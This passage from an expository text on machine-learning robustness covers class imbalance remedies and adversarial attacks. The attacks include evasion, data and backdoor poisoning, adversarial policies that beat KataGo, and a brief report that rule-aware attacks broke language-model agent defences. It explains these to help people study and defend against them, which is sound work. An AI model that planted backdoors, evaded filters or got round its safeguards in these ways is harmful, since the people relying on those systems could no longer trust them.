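At the second store, more than half of the alarms are false, although the filter treats each kind of app exactly as it did at the first. The reason is that

true alarms / false alarms = (recall / false-positive rate) × (malicious apps / harmless apps)

The first factor is 0.90 / 0.01 = 90 at both stores. The second is 1/9 at the first store and 1/99 at the second, so the number of true alarms per false alarm falls from 10 to 0.91. The second store would have to cut its false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.09% to match the first store's ratio without losing recall. With 0.1% malware, the original filter's precision would be 8.3%.

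Accuracy moves in the opposite direction because harmless apps are easier to classify correctly and there are now more of them. It is also a poor measure of the filter's usefulness, since a filter that passed every app at the second store would be 99.0% accurate.

If a store's malware rate fell from 10% to 1%, label shift would cause the drop in its filter's precision. In a store that has always had 1% malware, the filter's precision is permanently that low. The developers may discover this only after launch if they tested the filter on a collection with extra malware added.

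### The remedies

**Collecting more rare cases** is the only remedy that adds information about the rare class, but it can be slow. If 1% of apps are malicious, a developer has to check about 100,000 randomly chosen apps to find 1,000 malicious ones. Searching where malware is more common is faster, but the malware found there may not be typical.

**Resampling** changes the class shares in the training data. Undersampling discards common examples at random, usually until the classes are equal in size, which leaves the model less data to learn from. Oversampling duplicates rare examples, which can lead the model to memorise a few cases. SMOTE, a popular variant of oversampling, creates artificial examples instead. It takes a rare example, picks one of its nearest neighbours in the same class, and places a new example at a random point on the line between them. The result may be impossible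 in reality, such as a patient with a combination of laboratory values that no one could have.

Reweighting keeps all the data but multiplies the loss on each example by 1 / P(y), so that one malicious app counts as much as 99 harmless ones. This often has little effect on large neural networks. Menon and colleagues explain that a network that fits every training example perfectly has zero loss on each of them, so it remains optimal whatever the weights. Some methods go further and minimize the loss on the group where it is highest, which requires the developer to define the groups.

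**Moving the threshold** changes how high a probability must be before the system acts on it, without changing the trained model. With two classes, the prior correction amounts to lowering the threshold from 50% to the base rate. Like reweighting, moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other and adds no new information, but it takes little compute and is easy to reverse.

Choosing between candidate models by overall accuracy also favours those that neglect rare classes. In *Change is Hard*, Yang and colleagues found that picking the model with the best accuracy on its worst class worked surprisingly well, even without subgroup labels. They also found that raising accuracy on the worst group can lower other measures, including precision. In the app filter example, lowering the threshold to catch ten more malicious apps might raise the false-positive rate from 1% to 3%, which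 would reduce precision by adding 198 false alarms.

### When discarding data is the best one can do

On several benchmarks, undersampling does nearly as well as much more elaborate methods, even though it discards data. Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2023) try to explain this in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*. They consider two classes and a single feature x between 0 and 1. The distribution of x within each class can have almost any shape, provided that its density changes gradually, differing between any two values of x by no more than the distance between them. The training data are imbalanced, but the test data contain both classes equally.

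Write n for the number of rare examples in the training data. Chatterji and colleagues prove that for every learning method there is some problem of this kind on which its expected error exceeds the lowest possible error by at least

1 / (600 n^(1/3))

This bound does not include the number of common examples. A store with unlimited harmless apps would know exactly how common each feature value is among them. But to label a new app, it would still need to know whether the app's feature value is more common among malicious apps, which it could learn only from malicious apps.

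They then show that a simple method comes within a constant factor of this limit. It undersamples the common class until the two classes are the same size, divides the range of x into roughly n^(1/3) intervals, and predicts the majority label in each interval. Undersampling is therefore "minimax optimal", meaning that no method can improve on its worst case by more than a constant factor. Because of the cube root, halving the bound takes eight times as many rare examples. The bound is more useful for this rate than for its value, which is below 0.02 percentage points with 1,000 rare examples.

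To see if neural networks follow the same pattern, Chatterji and colleagues trained them to tell cats from dogs, starting with 2,500 cat pictures and 500 dog pictures. Adding only dog pictures raised accuracy on a balanced test by about six points, while adding only cat pictures helped little or not at all and sometimes lowered accuracy.

A worst-case theorem does not rule out better methods on particular data. On a skewed version of CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 categories, undersampling reached 53.1% accuracy and the best method reached 59.5%. On the worst group of MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, undersampling reached 68.9% and the best method 78.0%. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that a method can beat undersampling only by exploiting known structure in the data, and they doubt the value of designing "universal" remedies that ignore it. *Change is Hard* supports this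 doubt with its finding that methods help with some types of imbalance or shift but not others.

### The objection that imbalance is not a defect

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues argue that class imbalance is not a problem in itself and that correcting it can make a model worse by harming its calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 5% of the patients to whom it assigns a 5% risk turn out to have the condition. If 1% of patients have a condition and a developer balances the classes, the odds of having it rise by a factor of 99 in the training data. A model trained on that data then gives a patient whose true risk is 5% an estimate of about 84%.

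Their simulations matched this arithmetic. A calibration intercept measures how far a model's log odds are too high or too low on average, with zero as the ideal. For a condition affecting 1% of patients, balancing the classes should shift the intercept to −log 99, or about −4.6. The median intercepts were −4.5 or lower after every type of resampling, and between −0.05 and 0.03 without it. Resampling did not systematically improve the models' ranking of patients by risk.

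They also built models to estimate the probability that an ovarian tumour was malignant, using data from 3,369 premenopausal women, 20% of whom had a malignant tumour. With the usual 50% threshold, a standard model trained on the original data detected only 31% of malignant tumours and correctly identified 96% of benign ones. Resampling the training data raised recall to around 70%, but so did lowering the original model's threshold to 19.2%, the base rate in the training data. Lowering the threshold didn't change the estimated probabilities, whereas the resampled models overestimated risk so much that using them with a threshold of 30% or higher was worse than treating nobody.

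Chatterji and colleagues measure errors on balanced test data, where inflated probabilities for the rare class do no harm because the class is no longer rare. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues care about probabilities in the original population, so their result conflicts less with the undersampling theorem than it appears to.

The objection also leaves open what to do with a probability once a model has produced it. Someone has to choose a threshold, and the right choice depends on the cost of each error. If p is the probability that an app is malicious, flagging it is worthwhile if p times the cost of a miss exceeds (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. The threshold is therefore

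p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the store should flag only apps that are more than 50% likely to be malicious, and the most accurate classifier is the best one, even if it passes every app. If a miss is as harmful as 50 false alarms, the threshold is about 2%, so the store should flag the apps that are 34% likely to be malicious. The filter at the second store then does as much harm as 599 false alarms per 10,000 apps (ten misses and 99 false alarms), compared with 5,000 if the store passed every app.

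Van den Goorbergh and colleagues also link the threshold to how bad each kind of error is. They point out that a doctor who treats patients at a risk of 10% accepts up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. So imbalance does no harm if the probabilities are accurate and someone sets the threshold deliberately, but it does if the system uses 50% by default and misses are serious. Balancing the classes by default can also be wrong, because at a base rate of 1% it treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, whether or not anyone believes that.

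The argument applies more to skewed class ratios than to scarce examples. The models had at most 24 predictors, and even the smallest training sets contained about 25 patients with the condition. A malware family with three known examples is a harder problem that no choice of threshold will solve.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies have extended the objection beyond logistic regression. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained a range of models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, with and without resampling. They measured ranking as the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. Undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE changed this figure by only −0.004, −0.002 and −0.01, respectively. Resampling made the predicted probabilities less accurate, raising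 the Brier score (the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome) by 0.029 to 0.080.

In one dataset, 4% of 45,431 people had undiagnosed diabetes. Oversampling left one model's ranking score at 0.83 but raised its Brier score from 0.027 to 0.162. The oversampled model's probabilities were therefore worse than assigning everyone a 4% risk, which would have given a Brier score of 0.038.

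The exception on ranking was predicting low blood sugar in intensive care, with over 3.6 million readings, where undersampling improved the ranking score from 0.88 to 0.91. The team suggest that with so much data, discarding common cases may have kept them from dominating what the model learned. The Brier score still worsened, from 0.016 to 0.118. But the original model was also poorly calibrated, and its risk estimates were much too extreme, so training on unaltered data does not guarantee good probabilities.

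A developer who has already resampled can try to correct the predicted probabilities afterwards. This corrected the average risk in van den Goorbergh and colleagues' simulations of logistic regression, but it may work less well for more flexible models. Andersen and colleagues report that Carriero and colleagues simulated several machine-learning methods in a 2025 study and could not fully correct the miscalibration with standard techniques. Andersen and colleagues tested only exact balancing, and they note that a milder ratio, such as one rare case to four common ones, might distort the probabilities less.

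## Adversarial manipulation

Unlike natural distribution shift and structural class imbalance, adversarial manipulation involves someone who wants the model to err and can respond to its defences. If an app store's malware filter rejects an app, the author can rework it and submit it again, so the filter's error rate on last year's apps is a poor guide to how often it will miss that author's malware.

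### Threat models

No defence works against an attacker who can do anything, so a developer has to start from a threat model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides standard terms for the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

Adversarial attacks can target a system's availability, integrity or privacy. An attack on availability stops other people from using the system, for example by making it too inaccurate or too slow. An attack on integrity makes the system produce the outputs the attacker wants. An attack on privacy extracts information about the model or its training data, and need not cause any errors.

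An attacker may control some of the training data, the model's parameters, its source code or the inputs it receives in use. Some attackers can only submit queries and see the answers. Attackers' knowledge of the system ranges from "white-box", where they know everything, to "black-box", where they know little or nothing beyond the answers to queries. "Gray-box" is in between.

A threat model for the app store might describe a black-box attack on integrity, in which an author wants one harmful app to pass, can change that app as long as it still works, and learns only whether the store accepts it.

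Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers assume it to test a system against the worst case. Keeping a model secret is weak protection, because inputs that fool one model often fool others, so an attacker can develop an attack on a substitute model.

### Evasion and poisoning

In evasion, the attacker alters an input so that the model mislabels it, though a person would often still label it correctly. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. The attack doesn't change the model, so the model labels everyone else's inputs as before.

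Poisoning, by contrast, changes the model. Vassilev and colleagues divide it by effect:

- Availability poisoning makes the model worse on all inputs. In an early case from 2008, poisoned training emails made a spam filter flag more legitimate mail.
- Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers on a few chosen inputs.
- Backdoor poisoning teaches the model to give a chosen label whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input.

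In model poisoning, the attacker changes the model's parameters directly. An attacker who poisons data instead may not control the labels. For example, a malware author can submit files to a shared collection, but antivirus software labels them. "Clean-label" attacks don't require control of the labels.

A developer can usually detect availability poisoning from a fall in accuracy, precision or recall. A backdoor is harder to find because ordinary test data don't contain the trigger, so the test results look normal. It resembles a spurious feature that someone has planted. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. Developers can remove suspicious training examples, control who may add data and record where the data came from. These measures don't help against evasion,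 because it doesn't require access to the training data.

### Why average error says little about the worst case

Suppose a classifier computes a linear score from n = 10,000 inputs, such as the brightness values of a 100-by-100-pixel image:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the classifier chooses one label if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. If every input moves by 0.1 in a random direction, each move changes the score by +0.001 or −0.001. These changes mostly cancel out, and the typical size of their sum is

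0.001 × √10,000 = 0.1

An attacker can instead raise every input that has a negative weight and lower every input that has a positive one. All the changes then push the score the same way:

0.001 × 10,000 = 10

Each input moves by the same amount in both cases, but the effect is 100 times larger in the second. The ratio is √n, so it grows with the number of inputs. Under random changes, an image with a score of 3 is 30 standard deviations from misclassification, so a developer could test millions of randomly disturbed copies and never see an error. The attacker's change lowers the same image's score to −7, so it is misclassified.

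Neural networks aren't linear, but they show a similar gap between random and adversarial changes. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) added simulated fog and snow to photographs. Random weather barely affected the classifiers, but weather optimised to mislead them caused confident errors. Light snowfall with optimised flakes revealed more weaknesses than heavy random snowfall. Some researchers regard such failures as ordinary test errors that an attacker has searched for, but even if they are right, random testing is a poor way to find them.

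Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write the relation between the two kinds of error as

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unaltered cases that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but would get wrong after some permitted change. Robust error is the sum of the two. A low natural error does not guarantee a low boundary error. "Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" (Zhang et al., 2019) gives an example in which each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between narrow strips as wide as the largest permitted change. A classifier that labels every input correctly has a natural error of 0% but a robust error of 100%, because every input is close enough to a strip with the other label. A classifier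 that always answers "positive" has a natural error and a robust error of 50%.

The example exaggerates the conflict because moving x into the next strip also changes its correct label, while robust error is still measured against the original label. For real images, researchers try to set the perturbation limit low enough that the correct label doesn't change.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss that an attacker could cause on each example within a set limit ε:

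min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(y, f_θ(x + δ)) ]

Here θ is the model's parameters, δ is the change to the input, ‖δ‖ is the size of that change, and E is the average over examples (x, y).

The inner step, the maximum, simulates an attack by holding the model fixed and looking for the permitted change to the input that raises the loss most. A neural network usually has no formula for this change, so the training program searches in several small steps, each in a direction that raises the loss, and moves back inside the limit if a step exceeds it. The outer step, the minimum, holds the altered inputs fixed and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on them, using the original labels. The program repeats both steps because the new parameters have new weaknesses.

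For the linear score, the inner step can be solved exactly. If each input can change by up to ε = 0.1, the worst change moves the score by 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights, or 0.1 × 100 = 10. The outer step can reduce this by relying on fewer, stronger features. A score that used only 100 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, would still move by about 0.1 under random changes, but by only 1 under the worst change. This helps only if those 100 inputs contain enough information to predict the label.

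Zhang and colleagues proposed TRADES, a variant that separates the two aims in its loss. One term rewards correct answers on unaltered inputs, and the other penalises changes in the model's output when the input is altered within the limit. An adjustable factor sets the balance between them. TRADES reached about 57% robust accuracy in a setting where the defences in an earlier review had reached at most about 47%.

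All versions of adversarial training depend on the inner search for the worst change to an input. If the search misses that change, the model learns to resist only weak attacks. Vassilev and colleagues note that stronger attacks during training produce more resilient models. The search also adds a lot of computation to training, and the resulting models are usually less accurate on clean inputs.

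### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer on a given input. The linear score is easy to certify. If no permitted change can move the score by more than 10, any input whose score is above 10 or below −10 is safe, whatever method the attacker uses.

Formal verification tries to prove the same kind of statement about a neural network by analyzing its calculations. It takes a great deal of computation, and Vassilev and colleagues report that it scales poorly and supports only some types of operation.

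Randomized smoothing works with much larger networks. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. A small change to the original input shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't overturn a large majority. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of the copies gets the winning label, with p above one half, no change shorter than

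r = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.5 and p = 97.7%, this number is 2, so r = 1. Spread evenly over 10,000 inputs, a change of that length moves each one by 0.01. In practice the program estimates p from a finite sample of copies, which leaves a small chance that a certificate is wrong.

Adding more noise in randomized smoothing can extend the guarantee, but it lowers accuracy because the inputs become harder to classify. The method certifies only some of the test inputs. Its proof covers changes up to a certain length, so it does not apply if the attacker rotates the image, covers part of it or poisons the training data.

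### Limiting access, detecting attacks and responding

A developer can also make attacks harder without changing the model, for example by limiting submissions. Suppose each new version of a harmful app has a 1% chance of passing the filter, independently of the others. An attacker who can submit 300 versions has a 95% chance of getting at least one through, compared with just under 10% for an attacker limited to ten. Real attackers may do better because they can learn from each rejection. They learn less if the filter returns only a label, without a confidence score.

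Limits on queries to a model have to be tight. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries even when the attacker sees only labels or scores, and an attacker who practises on a substitute model may need very few.

Attempts to detect adversarial examples one at a time have a poor record. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods, and later work cited in the NIST taxonomy found that detection is as difficult as building a model that resists the attack. The store gets more evidence by looking at behaviour over time, such as one account submitting dozens of near-identical apps. It can then close the account, send similar apps to a human reviewer or retrain the filter on them. This doesn't prevent the first successful attack, but it may prevent the attacker from repeating it. However, a patient attacker can spread submissions over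 many accounts, and an automatic response to a false alarm punishes an honest developer.

### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Researchers usually measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks models by the result. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models listed there with ordinary models.

In three of the leaderboard's four tracks, the attacker may change each colour value of each pixel by up to a fixed number of steps on a scale from 0 to 255. In the fourth, the limit applies to the total length of the change. The accuracy figures are averages over all the models in a track. The last column gives the average difference in clean accuracy between each robust model and an ordinary model with the same or a similar architecture.

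| Dataset and limit | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Difference in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8 steps | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4 steps | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the eight-step limit had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. It misclassified 6.4% of the images without any attack, and the attacks broke a further 18.3%. The best ordinary model reaches 99.5% clean accuracy. An error rate under attack of about one in four is high after more than a decade of research, since CIFAR-10 is an easy dataset and the permitted changes are hard to see.

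Bunzel examined no CIFAR-10 models published after 2024, so the figures may miss recent progress. They also depend heavily on the limit. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small network with adversarial training had a robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 46.95% with a limit of 8 steps, 22.29% with 16 and 11.48% with 32.

### The Go programs

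The board game Go is a favourable place to test whether a sufficiently capable model has few exploitable weaknesses, because programs play it far better than people and learn it by playing against an opponent. An attacker can make only legal moves.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by playing against itself. They trained an adversary program by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see the network's parameters.

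The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, or looking ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevented such passes, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the defended version.

Repeating the training against this version produced an adversary with a different strategy, which was to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. Training this adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. It won over 97% of games against the original KataGo when KataGo used enough search to be superhuman, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture.

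The adversary lost to human amateurs, yet it beat KataGo, which could beat professionals. A Go expert on the team learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer.

KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions typical of the attack. The old adversary then won none of 50 games against a new version that used a little search. After further training against the new versions, the adversary won 47% of games even when KataGo used much more search.

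Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own continuing training on positions from known attacks. The second was nine rounds of alternating training, in which an adversary found a new attack and the defender learned to resist it. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional neural network with a vision transformer, in case the architecture caused the weakness. The team then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

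| Defended program | Positions searched per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of alternating training | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of alternating training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

These results came from different adversaries, most of which used variants of the ring attack. People saw little difference between the variants and found them all easy to counter, but the defended programs did not generalize from one variant to the next. The 91% result came from a new kind of attack that required only 6% as much computation as training the victim.

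The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games after the nine rounds won only 4% when the defended program searched 4,096 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues also found that learning to resist any fixed attack took much less computation than finding it. In their alternating procedure, the attacker's training took 18 times as much computation as the defender's. They conclude that a Go program might become fully robust if researchers could find attacks efficiently enough to train it against a very large collection. They also suggest updating the program while attackers are still learning to exploit it, since every attack above was trained against a fixed opponent.

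Go may be unusual, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, but *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) provides newer evidence from a card game. Programs that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 percentage points against an opponent trained to exploit them. This evidence is weaker than the Go results because it comes from a single training run per program, but it also suggests that playing strength is a poor measure of robustness.

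### Testing with adaptive attacks

When an attack fails, either the defence is strong or the attack is unsuited to it. Researchers can tell these explanations apart with an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. If the Go researchers had tested the defended KataGo only with the old adversary, they would have concluded that the defence worked.

Some image defences also appeared more robust than they were. Many attacks use the model's gradient, which shows how a small change to each input would affect the loss. A defence can make the gradient useless to the attacker without removing the inputs that cause errors. Standard attacks then fail, but attacks that approximate the missing gradient succeed. Vassilev and colleagues report that Tramèr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to circumvent 13 published defences. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025)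 reports that an attack using knowledge of the agents' rules usually succeeded within a few attempts against each language-model defence tested.

A tester has to tune the attack to each defence, rather than reuse one that was strong against another defence. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026), researchers trained agents with six defences and tested each against 432 attackers that differed only in their settings. The strongest 5% of attackers against one defence overlapped little with the strongest 5% against another.

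An adaptive attack can show that a defence is weak, but even a well-designed one cannot show that the defence is robust, because a better attack may exist. Robust accuracy measured with attacks is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, whereas a certificate gives a lower bound.

### Attacks that the defence was not trained on

Real attackers also often ignore the limit the developer prepared for. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, in which the attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images rather than mathematically optimised changes.

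Kang and colleagues measured how far protection extends to such unforeseen attacks. They trained 48 image classifiers against eight types of attack, using 100 of ImageNet's categories. For each classifier and attack, they computed a score:

score = 100 × (sum of the classifier's accuracies under the attack) / (sum of the best accuracies from training against that attack)

Both sums cover six strengths of the attack. A score of 100 means that the classifier does as well as classifiers trained to resist that attack. The table shows results for training against changes that are limited in how much they can alter each pixel value, as on most RobustBench tracks. The last column averages the scores for six other attacks, including simulated fog, simulated snow and image warping.

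| Training limit, in steps | Clean accuracy | Score, same type of attack | Score, six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Mild adversarial training tripled the score on unforeseen attacks, so some protection carries over. But increasing the limit from 4 steps to 16 raised the score on the familiar attack by 17 points and lowered the score on the others by almost five. A developer who looked only at the familiar attack would choose the model that does worse against other attacks. Training with a limit on the total length of the change did better, but its best average on the six other attacks was only 50.7.

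*Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework, addresses part of this problem by measuring the size of changes in three ways, so a model can't pass by being robust under only one measure. Kang and colleagues advise developers not to train on their six test attacks, because the attacks would then no longer be unforeseen.

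## Telling the three apart in hard cases

A fall in recall can have any of several causes, and a remedy for the wrong one may do nothing. Three tests help a developer to narrow them down:

- **Baseline test:** Would the error remain if nothing changed? If the model makes the same error on new data from its training distribution, a developer needs neither a shift nor an attack to explain it. Structural class imbalance is the likely cause if such errors fall mainly on rare classes. If they fall evenly, the cases may simply be hard.
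- **Change test:** Has the data changed since training? A change may come from natural distribution shift or from adversarial manipulation.
- **Response test:** Does whoever produces the input respond to the model? Flu patients don't develop new symptoms because a model diagnosed the last patient correctly, but malware authors do rework an app because a filter rejected it.

The first three rows of the table are clear cases, and the other four are borderline.

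| Case | Error remains if nothing changes | Data has changed | Producer responds to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural distribution shift | No | Yes | No |
| Structural class imbalance | Yes | No | No |
| Evasion | No | Yes | Yes |
| Photographs chosen because a model fails on them | In part | Yes | Only those who chose them |
| People adjusting to a published score | No | Yes | Yes, but not always to cause an error |
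| Poisoning that alters class shares | Yes, after training | In the training data | Yes |
| Attackers moving to a weak class | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Four borderline cases

The photographs in ImageNet-A are unaltered, but Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues selected them for *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) by looking for a model's mistakes. They downloaded photographs of 200 ImageNet classes from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr. They deleted a photograph if either of two versions of ResNet-50 labelled it correctly or gave the correct label more than 15% confidence. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained. A further filter for variety left 1,452, from which the team chose 80 by hand. DenseNet-121, which played no part in the selection, labelled only about 2% of the finished dataset correctly. Ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90% on standard ImageNet photographs of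 the same classes, and the team estimated that people score about 90% on ImageNet-A.

About 11% of the dragonfly photographs survived the first filter, so the two models would have made many of these errors without any selection. Selection raised the share of such photographs to 100%, which is a change in the data. The researchers selected photographs in response to ResNet-50, although the photographers hadn't taken them in response to any model. For ResNet-50, the dataset resembles the work of an attacker who can choose photographs but not alter them. For a model released in 2026, it is a fixed set of difficult photographs that nobody is adapting to that model's answers. The word "adversarial" in the paper's title could mislead a developer into using adversarial training, which Hendrycks and colleagues found lowered accuracy on these photographs.

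In strategic classification, people adjust their behaviour to a scoring rule they know. Suppose a lender approves anyone with a score of at least 60, and any applicant can gain up to five points by moving money between accounts just before applying. The lender will approve people whose original score was as low as 55. It can restore its original decisions by raising the bar to 65, but applicants who started between 60 and 65 now have to move money too. By contrast, someone who gains five points by paying off debts may have become a safer borrower, so approving her need not be an error.

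Moving money before a loan decision is adversarial manipulation only if the applicant is trying to obtain a wrong decision, and a creditworthy applicant wants the right one. The response test gives the same answer in both cases, and it matters more than intent for choosing a remedy. If the lender retrains its model on last year's applications, next year's applicants will adjust to the new rule, whereas retraining after a natural shift does not itself cause another shift.

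Poisoning can imitate structural class imbalance. Suppose 10% of the apps submitted to a store are malicious, but an attacker has added so many harmless apps to the store's training collection that only 1% of it is malware. The odds of malware fall from 1 to 9 to 1 to 99, so a filter that learns from this collection understates the odds by a factor of 11. It gives an app with a 50% chance of being malicious a probability of about 8%. An analyst who looks only at the class shares sees an ordinary skewed dataset. If the added apps are typical harmless ones, the prior correction described earlier repairs the damage completely, even though an attacker added them. The correction doesn't stop the attacker from adding more apps, or from choosing ones that distort what the filter learns about particular features. The store needs records of who contributed each app to find out whether someone skewed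 the collection on purpose.

An attacker can also exploit a weakness that imbalance created. If a store's filter misses most of a rare malware family, attackers who use other malware may notice and switch to that family. The weakness doesn't depend on these attackers, but their switch changes the mix of malware. The mix could also change because the rare family became popular for unrelated reasons. The store may not need to know which happened, because it should collect more examples of that family in either case.

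### Adversarial examples as the nearest errors

For images, some researchers have questioned whether attacks and distribution shift are separate problems at all. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that any classifier that makes mistakes on noisy images should be expected to have adversarial examples. Their argument has four premises:

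1. Image classifiers make errors on noisy images, even after training on noise. One CIFAR-10 model that trained on noisy images reached 99.9% accuracy on them, but only 77.5% on test images with the same noise.
2. If errors exist, then for every image that the classifier labels correctly there is a nearest input that it labels wrongly. An adversarial example is one of these nearby errors.
3. In a space with many dimensions, the nearest error to an image is much closer than a typical noisy copy of it.
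4. Neural networks behave enough like linear classifiers for the distances in the third premise to apply to them.

Adversarial examples at the distances researchers observe therefore need no special explanation. In the slides *The Robustness Problem*, Gilmer concludes that the nearest error is not a useful measure of robustness and that "the problem to study is robustness to distribution shift".

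For a linear classifier, the third premise is exact. If noise with standard deviation σ causes errors at a rate μ, the distance from the image to the nearest error is

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

This is the formula for randomized smoothing with p = 1 − μ. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance d to the nearest error is about 0.23. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a typical noisy copy lies at a distance of 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.54, which is about 24 times as far from the image as the nearest error.

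The fourth premise is an empirical claim. For each test image, Ford and colleagues measured the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and used an attack to search for the nearest error. Most images lay close to the linear prediction, though the fit was looser for individual images. The classifier labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of one panda photograph "miniature poodle", for which the formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.246. An attack targeting that label found an error at 0.189, but an attack allowing any wrong label found one at 0.024. The premise failed for an adversarially trained model of handwritten digits, which resisted small changes better than an ordinary model but did no better in noise.

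Ford and colleagues also use a theorem that makes no assumption about the shape of the region where errors occur. If a fraction μ of the noisy copies of an image cause errors, and μ is less than half, then at least half of the copies lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. However, the theorem bounds the distance from the noisy copies, not from the original image, where an attacker usually starts.

More recent evidence also suggests that some natural and adversarial errors have a common source. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. The adversarially trained model alone was right on 2,140 (4.28%), and the ordinary model alone was right on 5,002 (10.00%). Removing fine detail from the 2,140 photographs corrected the ordinary model's answer on 31.8% of them. Zhang and colleagues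 conclude that fine patterns of the kind attackers exploit can mislead a model even when nobody has altered the image. This may not explain all of these cases, because any two models disagree about some images, and almost any change to an image that a model got wrong gives it another chance to be right.

Even if all four premises hold, a shared weakness does not make the threats the same, because natural variation hits errors by chance while an attacker searches for one. Suppose a developer reduces the error rate in noise from 1% to 0.001%. Users who encounter random noise see a thousandth as many errors. But in the linear formula, the distance to the nearest error grows only from 0.23 to 0.43, so the change an attacker has to make to the image is less than twice as large.

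The argument also concerns artificial noise, which is a poor substitute for changes in the world. Taori and colleagues found almost no correlation between robustness to attacks and robustness on ImageNetV2. Gilmer himself treats security as a separate question, and he suggests in his slides that designers of secure systems should study how adversaries typically break such systems. Ford and colleagues say that a model with errors on randomly corrupted images is not secure, but they don't claim that a model without such errors would be.

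### The same hat in two buildings

Knowing what caused an error does not settle whether it is a security problem. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University made this point in *Comments on NIST IR 8269*, its response to a draft taxonomy of attacks (NIST, 2019). (The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is a later edition of the document that replaced this draft.) SEI's example is a model that counts the people in each frame of a video and makes mistakes when they wear winter hats.

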